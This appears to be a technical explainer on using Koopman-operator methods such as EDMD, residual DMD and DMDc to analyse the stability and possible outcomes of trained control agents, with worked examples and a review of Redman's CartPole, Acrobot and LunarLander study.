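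The number of samples needed for a uniform bound rises steeply with the number of state variables. A grid with 31 values for each of LunarLander's six continuous variables has about 890 million points. If each variable covers the same range as in the running example, the fill distance is still 0.12, because the centre of a six-dimensional cell is further from its corners than in lower dimensions. With k = 1, halving the bound takes about 1.6 times as many samples in one dimension and 16 times as many in six. Kernel EDMD also inverts a matrix with one row per sample, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of samples. Mezić and colleagues mention approximations that let kernel methods handle millions of points, still far fewer than this grid has.

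*Kernel Methods for the Construction of Certified Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a related bound for Koopman eigenfunctions, which suggests how much weaker an error bound becomes when it must hold uniformly. For a loop of smoothness m in d dimensions, the average error shrinks like h^m, but the uniform error seems to shrink only like h^(m − d/2), so in six dimensions the exponent is lower by three.

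The kernel bound also assumes that F has more than (d + 1)/2 + k continuous derivatives, which means at least five in six dimensions with k = 1. A ReLU policy usually puts kinks in the closed loop, and an agent that switches between separate commands can put jumps in it, so the theorem as stated covers neither case. Even for smooth policies, the theorem shows how quickly the error falls but not how large it is for a particular fit, because it proves that suitable constants exist without giving their values.

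### How errors grow over a run

A bound on one step leads to a bound on many. Suppose a surrogate S is within ε of the real loop F in every state it visits, and suppose F stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step. Let x be the agent's state, x̂ the surrogate's state and e the distance between them. After one more step the gap is

S(x̂) − F(x) = [S(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x)]

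The first bracket is at most ε and the second at most Le, so the new distance is at most Le + ε. If both start in the same state, the distance is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after T steps

ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

For L = 1, the sum is Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, the three cases give very different results.

| L | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00995 |
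| 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 |

When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε / (1 − L), which is 0.01 for L = 0.9, so the forecast can run for any number of steps. When L is above 1, the bound eventually grows exponentially. At L = 1.1, making the surrogate ten times as accurate extends the forecast by only about 24 steps.

The running example contains both cases. The slope of F is 1.1 − 0.3x², which is 1.1 at the boundary between the basins and 0.8 at the goal. As long as the agent and the surrogate both stay above about 0.82, L is at most 0.9 and the small bound applies. Over the whole range, L is 1.1, and an error of 1.16 is larger than the distance from the boundary to the goal, so we cannot tell from the bound which outcome the agent reaches.

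For most starts this bound is too loose, because the agent soon leaves the region where F stretches distances. From a start at 0.1, a surrogate that is off by 0.001 in the same direction at every step stays within about 0.04 of the agent. But from a start at 0.005, the agent moves up by only 0.0005 in the first step. A surrogate that errs downwards by 0.001 moves down instead, crosses 0 and ends near −1. The two are about 1 apart after 50 steps, so the bound is nearly exact for starts close to the boundary.

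An average bound is not enough, because the derivation requires the surrogate's error to be at most ε at x̂, a state that the surrogate has predicted and that may be far from any recorded one. The gap can also be split as [S(x̂) − S(x)] + [S(x) − F(x)]. The error then matters only at the states the agent visits, and L becomes the stretching factor of the surrogate. This version is easier to test against recorded runs, but a surrogate can have a bounded error and still converge to the wrong state. For example, the surrogate x⁺ = 0.965x has L = 0.965. Starting from 0.5, its largest one-step error along the agent's path is 0.06, so the formula allows a gap of up to 1.7, and the actual gap approaches 1.

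Estimating L from data requires the same care as estimating ε. Comparing recorded pairs of states gives only a lower limit on L, because an unrecorded pair may separate faster. If the agent switches between discrete actions, there may be no finite L. When the policy in the running example is u = +1 for x ≥ 0 and u = −1 for x < 0, two states on opposite sides of 0 are at least 0.2 apart after one step, however close they started. The formula then gives no bound for any run that comes near x = 0.

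### EDMD and LIME as the same kind of regression

LIME and EDMD come from different fields, but both choose a list of functions ψⱼ, sample states from a distribution μ, and look for the coefficients cⱼ that minimise

average over μ of |target(x) − Σⱼ cⱼψⱼ(x)|²

LIME fits its linear model by least squares, usually with a penalty on the coefficients. Korda and Mezić prove that EDMD is also a least-squares projection, with the recorded states as the sampling distribution. The two methods differ in the inputs to the least-squares formula.

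| | LIME | EDMD |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The policy's output | Each dictionary function, one step later |
| Functions ψⱼ | Readable features | The dictionary |
| Distribution μ | Samples weighted towards one state | The recorded states |
| Result | Coefficients for one output near one state | A matrix that predicts the next step |
| Data needed | Queries to the policy | Pairs of successive states |

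In the running example, the two regressions can even give the same model. Suppose a version of LIME explains the policy at x = 0 with equally weighted samples spread evenly from −a to a. The fitted slope is 2 − 0.6a². Putting this slope into the environment and taking an Euler step of 0.1 gives the multiplier

1 + 0.1(−1 + 2 − 0.6a²) = 1.1 − 0.06a²

which is exactly the multiplier that DMD finds from the trajectories. The choice of width that reverses a LIME explanation and the choice of recorded states that reverses DMD's verdict on stability are the same mistake here.

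LIME and EDMD therefore both depend on the samples and on the chosen functions, which are LIME's bins and EDMD's dictionary. Both also minimise an average error, so a large error in rare states adds little to that average.

Koopman theory's contribution is partly a matter of degree. LIME also has finite-sample results, such as the sample sizes that Tan and colleagues derived, which also concern the difference between a fit and its infinite-data limit. The kernel bounds go further by limiting the full error in every state of a region, at least for smooth loops with few variables.

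The invariance test is a more distinctive gain. When the dictionary has one function and the data average to zero, the test's score is √(1 − R²), so it contains the same information as R², the fidelity measure LIME users already know. With more functions, the score covers every observable the dictionary can express, whereas R² for one chosen output can be perfect while another output in the same model is badly wrong, as with x and x³.

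EDMD can also predict over multiple time steps. Its inputs and outputs are the same list of functions, so users can feed each prediction back into the matrix and bound the accumulated error with the growth formula. LIME approximates only the policy, so forecasting with it also requires the environment or a model of the environment.

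## Checking eigenvalues before reading stability from them

People often judge stability from the eigenvalues of a fitted Koopman matrix, without running the model at all. Write an eigenvalue as λ = re^(iθ), where r is its absolute value and θ its angle. After n steps, a complex pair contributes to a measurement in proportion to

rⁿ cos(nθ + c)

where c depends on the starting state. The size r sets decay or growth, as for real eigenvalues, and the angle sets the oscillation, with one full cycle every 2π/θ steps. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, fitted a Koopman model to monthly satellite data on Arctic sea ice. One eigenvalue was close to e^(πi/6), which has r = 1 and a cycle of 12 months, the yearly freeze and melt. Others had r ≈ 0.996, so their contributions fade over about 233 months.

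These readings are valid only if the eigenvalues belong to the system, which accurate predictions do not guarantee. In the running example, the dictionary with x and x³ predicts the next x exactly, but neither of its eigenvalues (1.02 and 0.67) matches the loop's slope at the boundary between the basins (1.1) or at the goal (0.8).

### Spurious and missing eigenvalues

A matrix for 100 observables has 100 eigenvalues whatever the agent does. If the dictionary is not invariant, some of them may come from the projection onto the dictionary and correspond to nothing in the agent's behaviour. This is usually called spectral pollution. *Beyond Invariant Dictionary* (2026) points out that nothing in EDMD's output distinguishes these spurious eigenvalues from genuine ones.

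Colbrook and Townsend (2021), in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*, use a frictionless pendulum as an example. Its swings never fade, so every genuine eigenvalue has absolute value 1. They ran EDMD with 152 functions and then with 964, and most of the eigenvalues were spurious. In a system like this, projection can shrink an observable but never enlarge it. Apart from sampling error, the spurious eigenvalues therefore have absolute values below 1, as if the pendulum had friction.

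A dictionary can also miss parts of the true spectrum. Suppose a state moves one place along an endless line at every step, and each dictionary function indicates whether the state is at one specific place. Even with unlimited data, every eigenvalue of the matrix is 0, as if all motion stopped at once, although the true spectrum is the circle of radius 1.

Estimating from too few samples scatters the eigenvalues further. *Sampling pseudospectrum for data-driven matrices* (2026) maps where they are likely to fall for a given sample size and finds that larger dictionaries need more data. But the map is centred on the eigenvalues of the infinite-data matrix, which may themselves be spurious.

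### Noise

Measurement noise can make an unstable loop look stable. Suppose x⁺ = λx and every recorded value contains independent noise. The noise in the later value averages out, but the noise in the earlier value inflates the variance by which least squares divides. If the state has variance S and the noise has variance σ², the fitted multiplier approaches

λS / (S + σ²)

If λ = 1.02 and the noise's standard deviation is a fifth of the state's, the estimate converges to 1.02/1.04 ≈ 0.98, so collecting more data does not correct the error.

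Forward-backward DMD corrects this bias by fitting one matrix forwards in time and another backwards, then taking the square root of the forward matrix times the inverse of the backward one. In this example it gives an eigenvalue of 1.019. But the correction assumes the noise is in the measurements. If gusts of wind move the craft itself, the ordinary fit has no such bias and the correction introduces one. For λ = 0.98 and gusts with 5% of the state's variance, forward-backward DMD gives 1.005, so a stable loop looks unstable.

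Wu, Brunton and Revzen (2021) had trouble using DMD on data from legged robots, so in *Challenges in Dynamic Mode Decomposition* they tested it with both kinds of noise. They simulated a three-dimensional linear system with a real eigenvalue of 0.8 and a complex pair of absolute value 0.5. Runs started at distance 1 from the resting point, both noises had a standard deviation of 0.05, and each fit used 100 data points. Because the system was linear, DMD could in principle have found the right answer.

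With first-order observables and a well-behaved system matrix, the estimates were close to the true eigenvalues. When second-order terms were added, the standard deviation rose to 0.25 for most eigenvalues, half the absolute value of the complex pair. The condition number was only 4, meaning that the system matrix stretched some directions four times as much as others. Only the slowest modes remained identifiable, which is somewhat reassuring because they determine stability.

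In another test, they moved the real eigenvalue towards 1. With 50-step runs, they eventually had to discard half the fits because they had too many real eigenvalues. Many two-step runs worked better than a few long ones, but runs of moderate length did better when the condition number exceeded 100. Forward-backward DMD and two other noise-resistant methods helped in some cases, but all three struggled with second-order observables.

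### Chaos and continuous spectrum

A list of eigenvalues cannot describe the motion of some systems. The spectrum of an operator contains its eigenvalues and, in infinite dimensions, may also contain a continuous range of values that only approximately behave like eigenvalues. Mezić and colleagues associate this continuous part with chaotic behaviour and note that many systems do not have it. The frictionless pendulum is not chaotic but also has a continuous spectrum, because larger swings take longer and so its frequencies fill a range.

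A finite matrix has finitely many eigenvalues, even when it approximates such systems. For example, the tent map, x⁺ = 2 min(x, 1 − x), is chaotic between 0 and 1. With the dictionary {1, x} and evenly spread data, EDMD gives the eigenvalues 1 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the eigenfunction x − ½, so the linear model predicts that the state reaches ½ in one step and stays there. From almost every starting point, the true state keeps jumping around the interval forever.

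### Residual DMD

Residual DMD, which Colbrook and Townsend introduced, checks each eigenpair against the recorded next states. Checking it against the fitted matrix K would be useless, because Kv − λv is zero for every eigenpair by definition.

1. Build Ψ_X and Ψ_Y as in EDMD, but with one snapshot per row instead of one per column.
2. Compute K = Ψ_X⁺Ψ_Y and its eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors v. Each v combines the dictionary functions into one observable.
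3. For each pair, compute the residual ‖(Ψ_Y − λΨ_X)v‖ / ‖Ψ_X v‖.
4. Discard every pair whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance ε.

The residual is the typical error from assuming that one step multiplies this observable by λ, relative to the observable's size. Computing it requires one more matrix than EDMD uses, and *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) builds that matrix from the same snapshots. For the tent map, x − ½ has a residual of 1, so the test rejects it. The values below are for the running example with unlimited data from −1.5 to 1.5.

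| Dictionary | Eigenvalue | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.965 | 0.059 |
| x, x³ | 1.024 | 0.028 |
| x, x³ | 0.666 | 0.102 |

A residual tolerance of 0.05 removes the eigenvalue 0.965, which had made the boundary at 0 look stable. It keeps the eigenvalue 1.024, but this is weak evidence of growth because it exceeds 1 by 0.024, which is less than its residual. The corresponding observable, x − 0.23x³, roughly resembles the sign of x, which has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

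Small residuals can also add up. If the Koopman operator enlarges no observable and |λ| is at most 1, a residual of ε leads to an error of at most nε after n steps. A residual of 0.01 therefore allows an error of up to 0.5 after 50 steps.

Like the consistency index, the residual can miss large errors in rare states and is uninformative when there are no more pairs than functions. The test therefore needs plenty of data, preferably new. Someone with a simulator can also choose the starting states. Colbrook and Townsend show that with evenly spaced states in one dimension, halving the weights of the two end points makes the error in EDMD's matrices shrink like 1/M² instead of 1/M, where M is the number of states.

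In the sea-ice data, Colbrook and colleagues found 17 reliable eigenvalues among many spurious ones. Twelve described the average ice cover and the yearly cycle, and the other five described slow decay, which an earlier DMD analysis had not found in the Arctic. When forecasting more than one month ahead, forecasts that avoided the spurious eigenvalues were more accurate than a leading deep-learning model and a leading physical model. This supports the filtering, but accurate forecasts alone do not prove that each eigenvalue is genuine.

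*Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* filters combinations of observables instead of eigenvalues. In a test on a Duffing oscillator with a dictionary of 100 polynomials, about 60 combinations stayed almost within the span of the dictionary when advanced one step. Keeping only these gave better short-term forecasts than keeping the same number chosen by singular value, the usual criterion. Long-term forecasts were about equally good.

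### Pseudospectra

The ε-pseudospectrum of a matrix A is the set of eigenvalues that A could have after a change of size at most ε. Equivalently, it is the set of λ for which some unit vector v satisfies ‖Av − λv‖ ≤ ε. The residual is the same kind of quantity as ‖Av − λv‖. Colbrook and Townsend prove that, with unlimited data, every eigenvalue that passes the residual test lies in the ε-pseudospectrum of the Koopman operator.

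They also compute the pseudospectrum directly. For each point on a grid of complex numbers, their algorithm finds the observable in the dictionary with the smallest residual. This can reveal parts of the spectrum that EDMD's eigenvalues miss. For the pendulum, the computed region approaches the correct ring around the circle of radius 1 as the dictionary grows.

If the region around an eigenvalue crosses the unit circle at the accuracy of the fit, we cannot tell from the eigenvalue whether disturbances decay or grow.

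### What no algorithm can learn

Better algorithms cannot remove every such doubt. Colbrook and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm converges to the correct spectrum for every smooth, invertible map of the interval from 0 to 1 with bounds on its derivatives, even with unlimited snapshots. No randomised algorithm can guarantee more than a 50% chance of success across these maps. The same limits hold for continuous, invertible maps of a disc that preserve area. The proofs construct adversarial systems that fit the data but mislead the algorithm.

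The running example belongs to the first class once it is restricted to states from −1 to 1 and rescaled. The theorem rules out only a method that works for the whole class, so this example's spectrum may still be learnable.

Their algorithm converges and supplies error bounds if the system preserves volume and the user knows a limit on how far apart F can send two nearby states. A loop that settles into an attractor does not preserve volume, but they write that this condition can be relaxed in many such cases. The second condition suits agents better, since a builder with the network's weights and a smooth simulator may be able to compute the limit. Someone who only needs to know whether a known resting point is stable can avoid the problem by estimating the Jacobian there, because it has finitely many entries.

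### When correct eigenvalues mislead

Even an accurate eigenvalue describes only its own observable. In the continuous-time running example, the eigenfunction 1 − 1/x² decays whether the state approaches the goal or the unsafe outcome. Strässer and colleagues describe how eigenfunctions can support stability analysis, but this requires the functions themselves, not just a list of eigenvalues below 1.

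Eigenvalues also describe the long run and can hide what happens on the way. Take the system

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + 10x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂

A linear system whose matrix has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9. If x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ starts at 1, then x₁ is 10n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ after n steps.

| Step | x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 27.0 |
| 40 | 6.6 |
| 63 | 0.9 |

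The disturbance grows to about 39 times its original size and takes 63 steps to fall back below that size. If x₁ were a lander's sideways position and x₂ its tilt, a small tilt could carry the craft far off the pad before both returned to zero. In a nonlinear loop, the temporary growth could also push the state into another basin of attraction, from which it would never return.

This happens because the matrix is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If the second 0.9 were 0.8, the eigenvectors would be (1, 0) and (−100, 1), which are nearly parallel. The starting state (0, 1) would then equal 100 times the first eigenvector plus the second. Their x₁ components, 100 and −100, cancel at first but shrink at different rates, so x₁ rises to about 27.

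Colbrook and Townsend note that pseudospectra can detect such growth. For the matrix with two eigenvalues of 0.9, changing one entry by 0.004 can move an eigenvalue to 1.1. By the Kreiss matrix theorem, some disturbance must then grow by a factor of at least (1.1 − 1)/0.004 = 25. For a small matrix, it is simpler to compute the powers A, A², A³, … and record the most that each can amplify a disturbance. A safety claim about the worst state along a trajectory requires the largest of these values as well as the eigenvalues.

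## Agents that can end in more than one outcome

An agent that may finish either safely or unsafely has at least two attractors. A surrogate with only one attractor predicts the same outcome from every starting state, so anyone relying on it would wrongly rule out an outcome. The global fit in the running example made this error by settling at 0. For a wide class of agents, a better dictionary cannot fully fix the problem, because no finite list of continuous observables gives an exact linear model that distinguishes the outcomes.

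Part of the reason is that a linear system dz/dt = Az never has two isolated resting points. If Az₁ = 0 and Az₂ = 0, then every point on the straight line through z₁ and z₂ is also a resting point. This doesn't rule out a Koopman model of an agent with several isolated resting points, because the agent's states fill only a curve or surface in the larger space of observables. The curve might cross a line of resting points at three separate places, one for each resting point of the running example.

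### The collapse theorem

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove that this cannot happen under conditions that many agents meet. Call F a lift if it turns each state into a finite list of observables that follow a linear system exactly, so that F(x(t)) = e^(At) F(x(0)). A limit set is the set of states that a trajectory keeps coming arbitrarily close to as time goes on. It can be a stable resting point or a cycle, and also an unstable resting point, since a run that starts exactly there stays there. The theorem has three main conditions:

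- The lift is continuous.
- Every trajectory stays in a compact part of the region, so none runs off to infinity or towards a point missing from the region.
- The region contains more than one limit set, but at most countably many, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The region must also be path-connected, meaning that a continuous path within it joins any two of its states. The lift then maps every limit set to the same place, no matter how many observables it has. In the running example, F(−1) = F(0) = F(1), so even a nonlinear decoder could not determine from the lifted end state whether the agent had ended safely.

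The proof relies on linear systems having closed basins. The gap between two trajectories of a linear system obeys the same linear equation as the trajectories. If the trajectories are bounded, the gap never exceeds a fixed multiple of its initial size. So if a sequence of starts approaches a point z, and all of them lead to the same limit set, z must lead there too. The basins of a nonlinear system need not be closed. In the running example, the starts 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, ... all reach +1, but their limit, 0, does not.

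Suppose the running example had a continuous lift F. As starts above 0 approach 0, their lifted versions approach F(0). The lifted trajectories from these starts all end at F(1), so the one from F(0) must end there too. But a run from 0 never moves, so F(0) = F(1). Approaching 0 from below gives F(0) = F(−1) in the same way. For the general case, Liu and colleagues use a theorem of Sierpiński, which implies that a path-connected set cannot be divided into several disjoint closed pieces, whether finitely or countably many.

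Switching between discrete actions does not avoid the collapse in this example. Suppose the policy is u = +1 for x ≥ 0 and u = −1 otherwise, so that a run from 0 reaches +1 and a run from any negative start reaches −1. Because negative starts can be arbitrarily close to 0, the lifted run from 0 must end at F(−1). It also ends at F(1), so F(−1) and F(1) are again equal.

### What more data does to a learned lift

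A learned lift has to satisfy the linear equation only at the recorded pairs of states, so with few pairs, a function that separates the outcomes may fit perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that enough pairs rule out any continuous function that gives two limit sets different values, including polynomials and neural networks, provided that the recorded states eventually fill the whole region and the sampling interval is sufficiently short. After some finite number of pairs, no linear system fits the function's values at all of them.

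The result applies to fits with zero error, but least squares tolerates some error, and a steep function can make that error small. In the running example, tanh(20x) is close to +1 for most positive states and close to −1 for most negative ones. If we treat it as unchanging along each run, its residual is about 0.008 for states spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. With tanh(200x), the residual falls to about 0.0025. A flexible network can therefore approach a jump instead of collapsing, and its average error will look good.

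A surrogate that used tanh(20x) as the final position would make most of its mistakes near the boundary. For example, it would predict that a start at 0.01 ends near 0.2, where the agent never comes to rest. A linear surrogate with continuous observables can't avoid mistakes of this kind if its forecasts settle and it predicts −1 for some starts and +1 for others. Its final forecast is a fixed linear combination of the observables at the start, so it varies continuously with the start and must take every value between −1 and +1 for other starts.

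### An exact linear law that omits the outcome

For the running example, Liu and colleagues use the lift y = x⁻² − 1, which is the eigenfunction 1 − 1/x² with its sign reversed. Away from x = 0,

dy/dt = −2x⁻³(x − x³) = −2x⁻² + 2 = −2y

This law is exact, so it gives correct settling times. When x starts at 0.5, y falls from 3 to 0.0203, its value at x = 0.99, in 2.5 units of time. When x starts at 0.01, y starts at 9,999 and takes 6.6 units to fall to the same value.

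However, y is the same at x and −x, so it is 0 at both +1 and −1. A linear model of y fits every recorded pair exactly, with an R² of 1 and a residual of 0. It would also pass an invariance test. Someone who saw only this model would correctly conclude that the agent always settles, but could not tell that half of the starts lead to the unsafe outcome.

Bakker, Ramachandran and Rosenthal (2020) give a general reason in *Learning Bounded Koopman Observables*. An eigenfunction changes by a factor of e^(λt) along a run but cannot change at a resting point, so if λ is not zero, the eigenfunction must be zero at every resting point. Only eigenfunctions with λ = 0, or a factor of 1 per step, can separate such outcomes. In a connected region where every run settles at one of a few resting points, an eigenfunction that separates them must be discontinuous. Even an accurate list of decay rates therefore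 does not show which resting point the agent reaches.

In the running example, the missing function is s, the sign of x. Together, s and y determine the state, since x = s/√(1 + y). Both functions are continuous if 0 is removed, but removing it splits the line into two unconnected pieces with one limit set each, so the theorem does not apply. If 0 is included, s jumps there and y becomes infinite.

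### The dispute over several resting points

Researchers long disagreed about how general this obstacle is. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015) claimed in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* that a system with several fixed points never has a finite linear model that includes the state. They reasoned that a linear system has only one fixed point, but some linear systems have a whole line of them.

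In 2019, Bakker, Nowak and Rosenthal gave a counterexample with discontinuous observables. Pan and Duraisamy (2023), in *On the lifting and reconstruction of nonlinear systems with multiple invariant sets*, describe it as a one-variable system whose linear model contains the state and functions that indicate which basin the state is in. The collapse theorem does not apply to it because its lift is not continuous. Liu and colleagues show how to build a discontinuous one-to-one lift for any one-variable system with finitely many isolated resting points, provided its runs extend forever both forward and backward in time.

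The smooth counterexample came from Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*. They start from a linear system in three dimensions:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x, dz/dt = 0

Every point on the z-axis is at rest, and every other trajectory stays at a constant height. The construction takes the horizontal planes at heights 0 and 1, cuts a quadrant out of each, and joins the cut edges with a smooth sheet made of complete trajectories. The surface meets the z-axis only at heights 0 and 1, so motion on it is a smooth two-dimensional system with two isolated resting points, contained in a linear system. A version whose observables include the state itself uses 20 dimensions.

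The condition on compactness does not hold for this example, because most of its runs go off to infinity. Both resting points are also unstable, so the example cannot model an agent with a safe and an unsafe attractor. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon, 2023) covers that case. It proves that a continuous-time system on a connected space has no continuous one-to-one lift if it has a compact attractor whose basin is not the whole space, even if some runs are unbounded. Any such lift on the basin grows to infinity towards the edge, as y does near 0, so it cannot continue across.

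They also give an example that does not meet the countability condition. When a sphere rotates about its axis, the motion is already linear in the three coordinates. The two poles are isolated resting points, but neither attracts any other point. Each circle of latitude is a separate limit set, so there are uncountably many limit sets.

The 2015 claim was therefore too broad, but its conclusion holds for agents with two stable outcomes in a connected state space. A finite linear model with continuous observables cannot describe the whole of such an agent exactly.

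### One surrogate per basin

This obstacle does not arise within a single basin. Kvalheim and Arathoon prove that the basin of a stable resting point always has a continuous one-to-one lift, though it may need more observables than there are state variables. The basin of a stable cycle, such as a walking gait, has such a lift only if every run falls into step with some run on the cycle, and that matching run varies continuously with the starting state.

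Williams and colleagues did this for the Duffing oscillator. They divided the recorded states with the eigenfunction that had separated the basins, using its average value as the threshold, then chose new dictionary centres and ran EDMD again on each part. The linearisation at each stable resting point has the continuous-time eigenvalue −0.25 + 1.392i. The two fits gave −0.237 + 1.387i and −0.24 + 1.35i, so both the decay rate and the oscillation frequency were nearly right. The eigenfunctions had visible errors near the edges of the basins.

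Each surrogate is valid only while the agent stays in that surrogate's basin. If a gust pushes the state across the boundary, the surrogate doesn't represent the change, so a safety claim based on it needs a separate bound on disturbances.

Even inside one basin, a finite linear model may not give the state exactly. For positive x,

x = 1/√(1 + y) = 1 − y/2 + 3y²/8 − …

Each power of y is an eigenfunction, so cutting off this series gives a linear readout. With the three terms shown, the readout is 0.903 at x = 0.9, but 2.875 at x = 0.5. The full series converges only for x above about 0.71.

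### Joining the basins with indicator functions

Pan and Duraisamy combine the separate models into one by multiplying each basin's observables by an indicator function, which is 1 inside the basin and 0 outside. An undisturbed run never changes basin, so each indicator is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. If each basin has an exact finite model, the combined model is linear and recovers the state almost everywhere, usually except on the boundary.

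Building such a model requires knowing the basins in advance. The indicator already contains the whole answer to the safety question, and the matrix leaves it unchanged at every step. The model can therefore explain how the agent approaches each outcome, but not why a given start leads to one outcome rather than the other.

Pan and Duraisamy also show that if two basins are mirror images, data from one are enough to model both. This works for the Duffing oscillator, whose equations are exactly symmetric. A trained network rarely has exact symmetry, so mirrored data from the safe basin are weak evidence about the unsafe one.

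A neural network can approximate the indicators from data. In *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation*, Berger and Jungers (2026) repeatedly train a network to reproduce, at each recorded state, the value that the previous network gives for the state one step later. Components with smaller eigenvalues fade, leaving those with eigenvalues near 1. On the Duffing oscillator, with 10,000 state pairs, they obtained two functions with relative one-step errors of 0.10 and 0.057, whose flat parts roughly matched the basins. With polynomials of degree three or six, EDMD recovered the constant function but had an error of 0.58 on the next one. Berger and Jungers do not present their result as a certified basin, and the errors mean that the functions still change along some runs.

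Basins also move when conditions change. A constant push of −0.1 in the running example shifts the boundary from 0 to about 0.101 and the unsafe resting point from −1 to about −1.047. A start at 0.05 now ends at that unsafe point, but an indicator fitted without the push would still label it safe. *Nonlinear Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (2022) uses a nonlinear model to estimate the basins of a Duffing oscillator under several constant forces. The paper notes that EDMD would need data from starts spread evenly over the region, with the force held constant.

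Reprojection can also preserve several outcomes, at the cost of a nonlinear predictor whose eigenvalues no longer show where it settles.

### Detecting several outcomes

The most direct check is to run the agent itself from starting states spread over the region the safety claim covers, then cluster the final states. Two well-separated clusters strongly suggest two attractors. If runs can end in cycles, it is better to cluster each run's average state over its last part, because final states on the same cycle can be far apart.

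Runs have to be long enough for the system to settle. Williams and colleagues used runs of 2.5 units of time, during which oscillations near a stable resting point shrink only by about half. Shrinking them to 1% of their original size takes about 18 units. Runs that start near a boundary can take even longer, so the tester should confirm that the system has stopped moving in each run before clustering it.

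An agent can have more than one outcome even when every sampled run ends in the same cluster. If an unsafe basin covers 1% of the region, 300 random starts will all miss it about 5% of the time. For a basin that covers 0.1%, about 3,000 starts give the same 5% chance of missing it.

The user can then evaluate the surrogate's observables at the centre of each cluster. If their values are nearly equal at two end states, as y is at +1 and −1, the lift has collapsed and the surrogate cannot distinguish those outcomes. This test can detect the collapse even when the surrogate's one-step error is zero.

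When only recorded data are available, fitting separate models to different parts of the state space can suggest that an agent has more than one outcome. In the running example, the DMD fit with a constant term put the resting point at 0.98 for states around the goal. By symmetry, the same fit around the unsafe outcome puts it at −0.98. Another sign is an eigenvalue close to 1 besides the one for the constant function. Such an eigenvalue can also come from very slow motion or from a quantity that the loop conserves, so the user should check whether its eigenfunction is flat at different levels in different regions.

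## Models that treat the agent's actions as inputs

Dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc) gives the action its own matrix, which a model of the whole closed loop lacks. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, proposed it to recover a system's internal dynamics without the confounding effect of control, and to measure what the control does. The surrogate is an LTI (linear time-invariant) model,

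z⁺ = Az + Bu

where z is the state, or a dictionary evaluated at the state, u is the action, and A and B never change.

Fitting a dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc) model requires records of the state, the action and the next state. Each column of a matrix Ω holds one state with its action underneath, and the corresponding column of Y holds the next state. The least-squares solution is [A B] = YΩ⁺. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* reports that DMDc does surprisingly well in control, even for strongly nonlinear systems.

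People usually look at two numbers in the result. They treat the largest absolute eigenvalue of A as a measure of stability, and the rank of the controllability matrix as a measure of influence. For a z with n entries, that matrix is

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

B contains the effect of an action after one step, AB contains its effect after two, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a sequence of actions can move z. If the rank equals n and actions can be of any size, then for any two states, some sequence of actions takes the model from the first to the second.

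### What A and B describe

In the running example, discretizing the environment with an Euler step of 0.1 gives x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1u. DMDc recovers this equation exactly from records of the trained agent, whose policy is u = 2x − x³. The fitted model has an eigenvalue of 0.9, which indicates stability, and a rank of 1, the highest possible. But the agent moves away from 0, and half of all starting points lead to the unsafe outcome.

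A and B are both correct, but they describe the environment. With no action, x drifts back to 0, and actions can move it. A policy of u = −x³, which brings every run to 0, would give the same A and B. To assess the agent, one has to include the policy's slope J. The closed-loop multiplier is A + BJ, which is 1.1 at the boundary between the basins and 0.8 at the goal.

The rank also does not measure how strong an influence is. Suppose A has 0.9 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B is (1, 0.001). The rank is 2, so the model counts as fully controllable, but holding the input at 1 forever shifts the second variable by only 0.005. A high rank describes what some sequence of actions could do, and the policy may act very differently.

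### Redman's three tasks

Redman applied DMDc to agents in three standard environments, each trained with PPO or A2C, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each environment, Redman studied 25 independently trained agents and fitted a model to 100 new runs at every saved checkpoint.

| Task | Training epochs | Checkpoint every | Longest run | Time delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1,000 | 200 | 200 steps | 4 |
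| Acrobot | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 steps | 5 |
| LunarLander | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 steps | 5 |

The actions in all three are discrete. Redman coded each action as a list of on-off inputs, so "left" in CartPole is (1, 0) and "right" is (0, 1).

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns a reward of 1 for every step until it fails. After the first 200 epochs, the PPO agents did better than the A2C agents and had a largest eigenvalue closer to 1. Redman interprets this eigenvalue difference as greater stability. The rank rose during training and was similar for both algorithms.

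The A2C agents' reward stayed almost flat for 1,000 epochs, but late in that period their largest eigenvalue fell and their rank rose. Redman suspected that the agents were improving in a way the reward did not yet show, and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to rise and was much higher by epoch 1,600. Redman suggests that the two metrics could serve as "hidden progress measures", which reveal a change inside a model before its performance improves.

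In Acrobot, the agent applies torque to the joint of a two-link arm until the free end swings above a set height, and receives a reward of −1 for each step before then. The A2C agents reached a total reward of about −300 within 2,000 epochs, while their largest eigenvalue fell rapidly. The PPO agents improved more slowly but eventually earned higher rewards, with a larger fall in the eigenvalue and a larger rise in rank. At 6,000 epochs, the two groups had similar rewards but very different ranks.

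In LunarLander, the PPO agents again did better after the first checkpoint, when the largest eigenvalue was smaller and the rank was higher. The A2C agents improved on both metrics at first and then stalled, consistent with their lower rewards.

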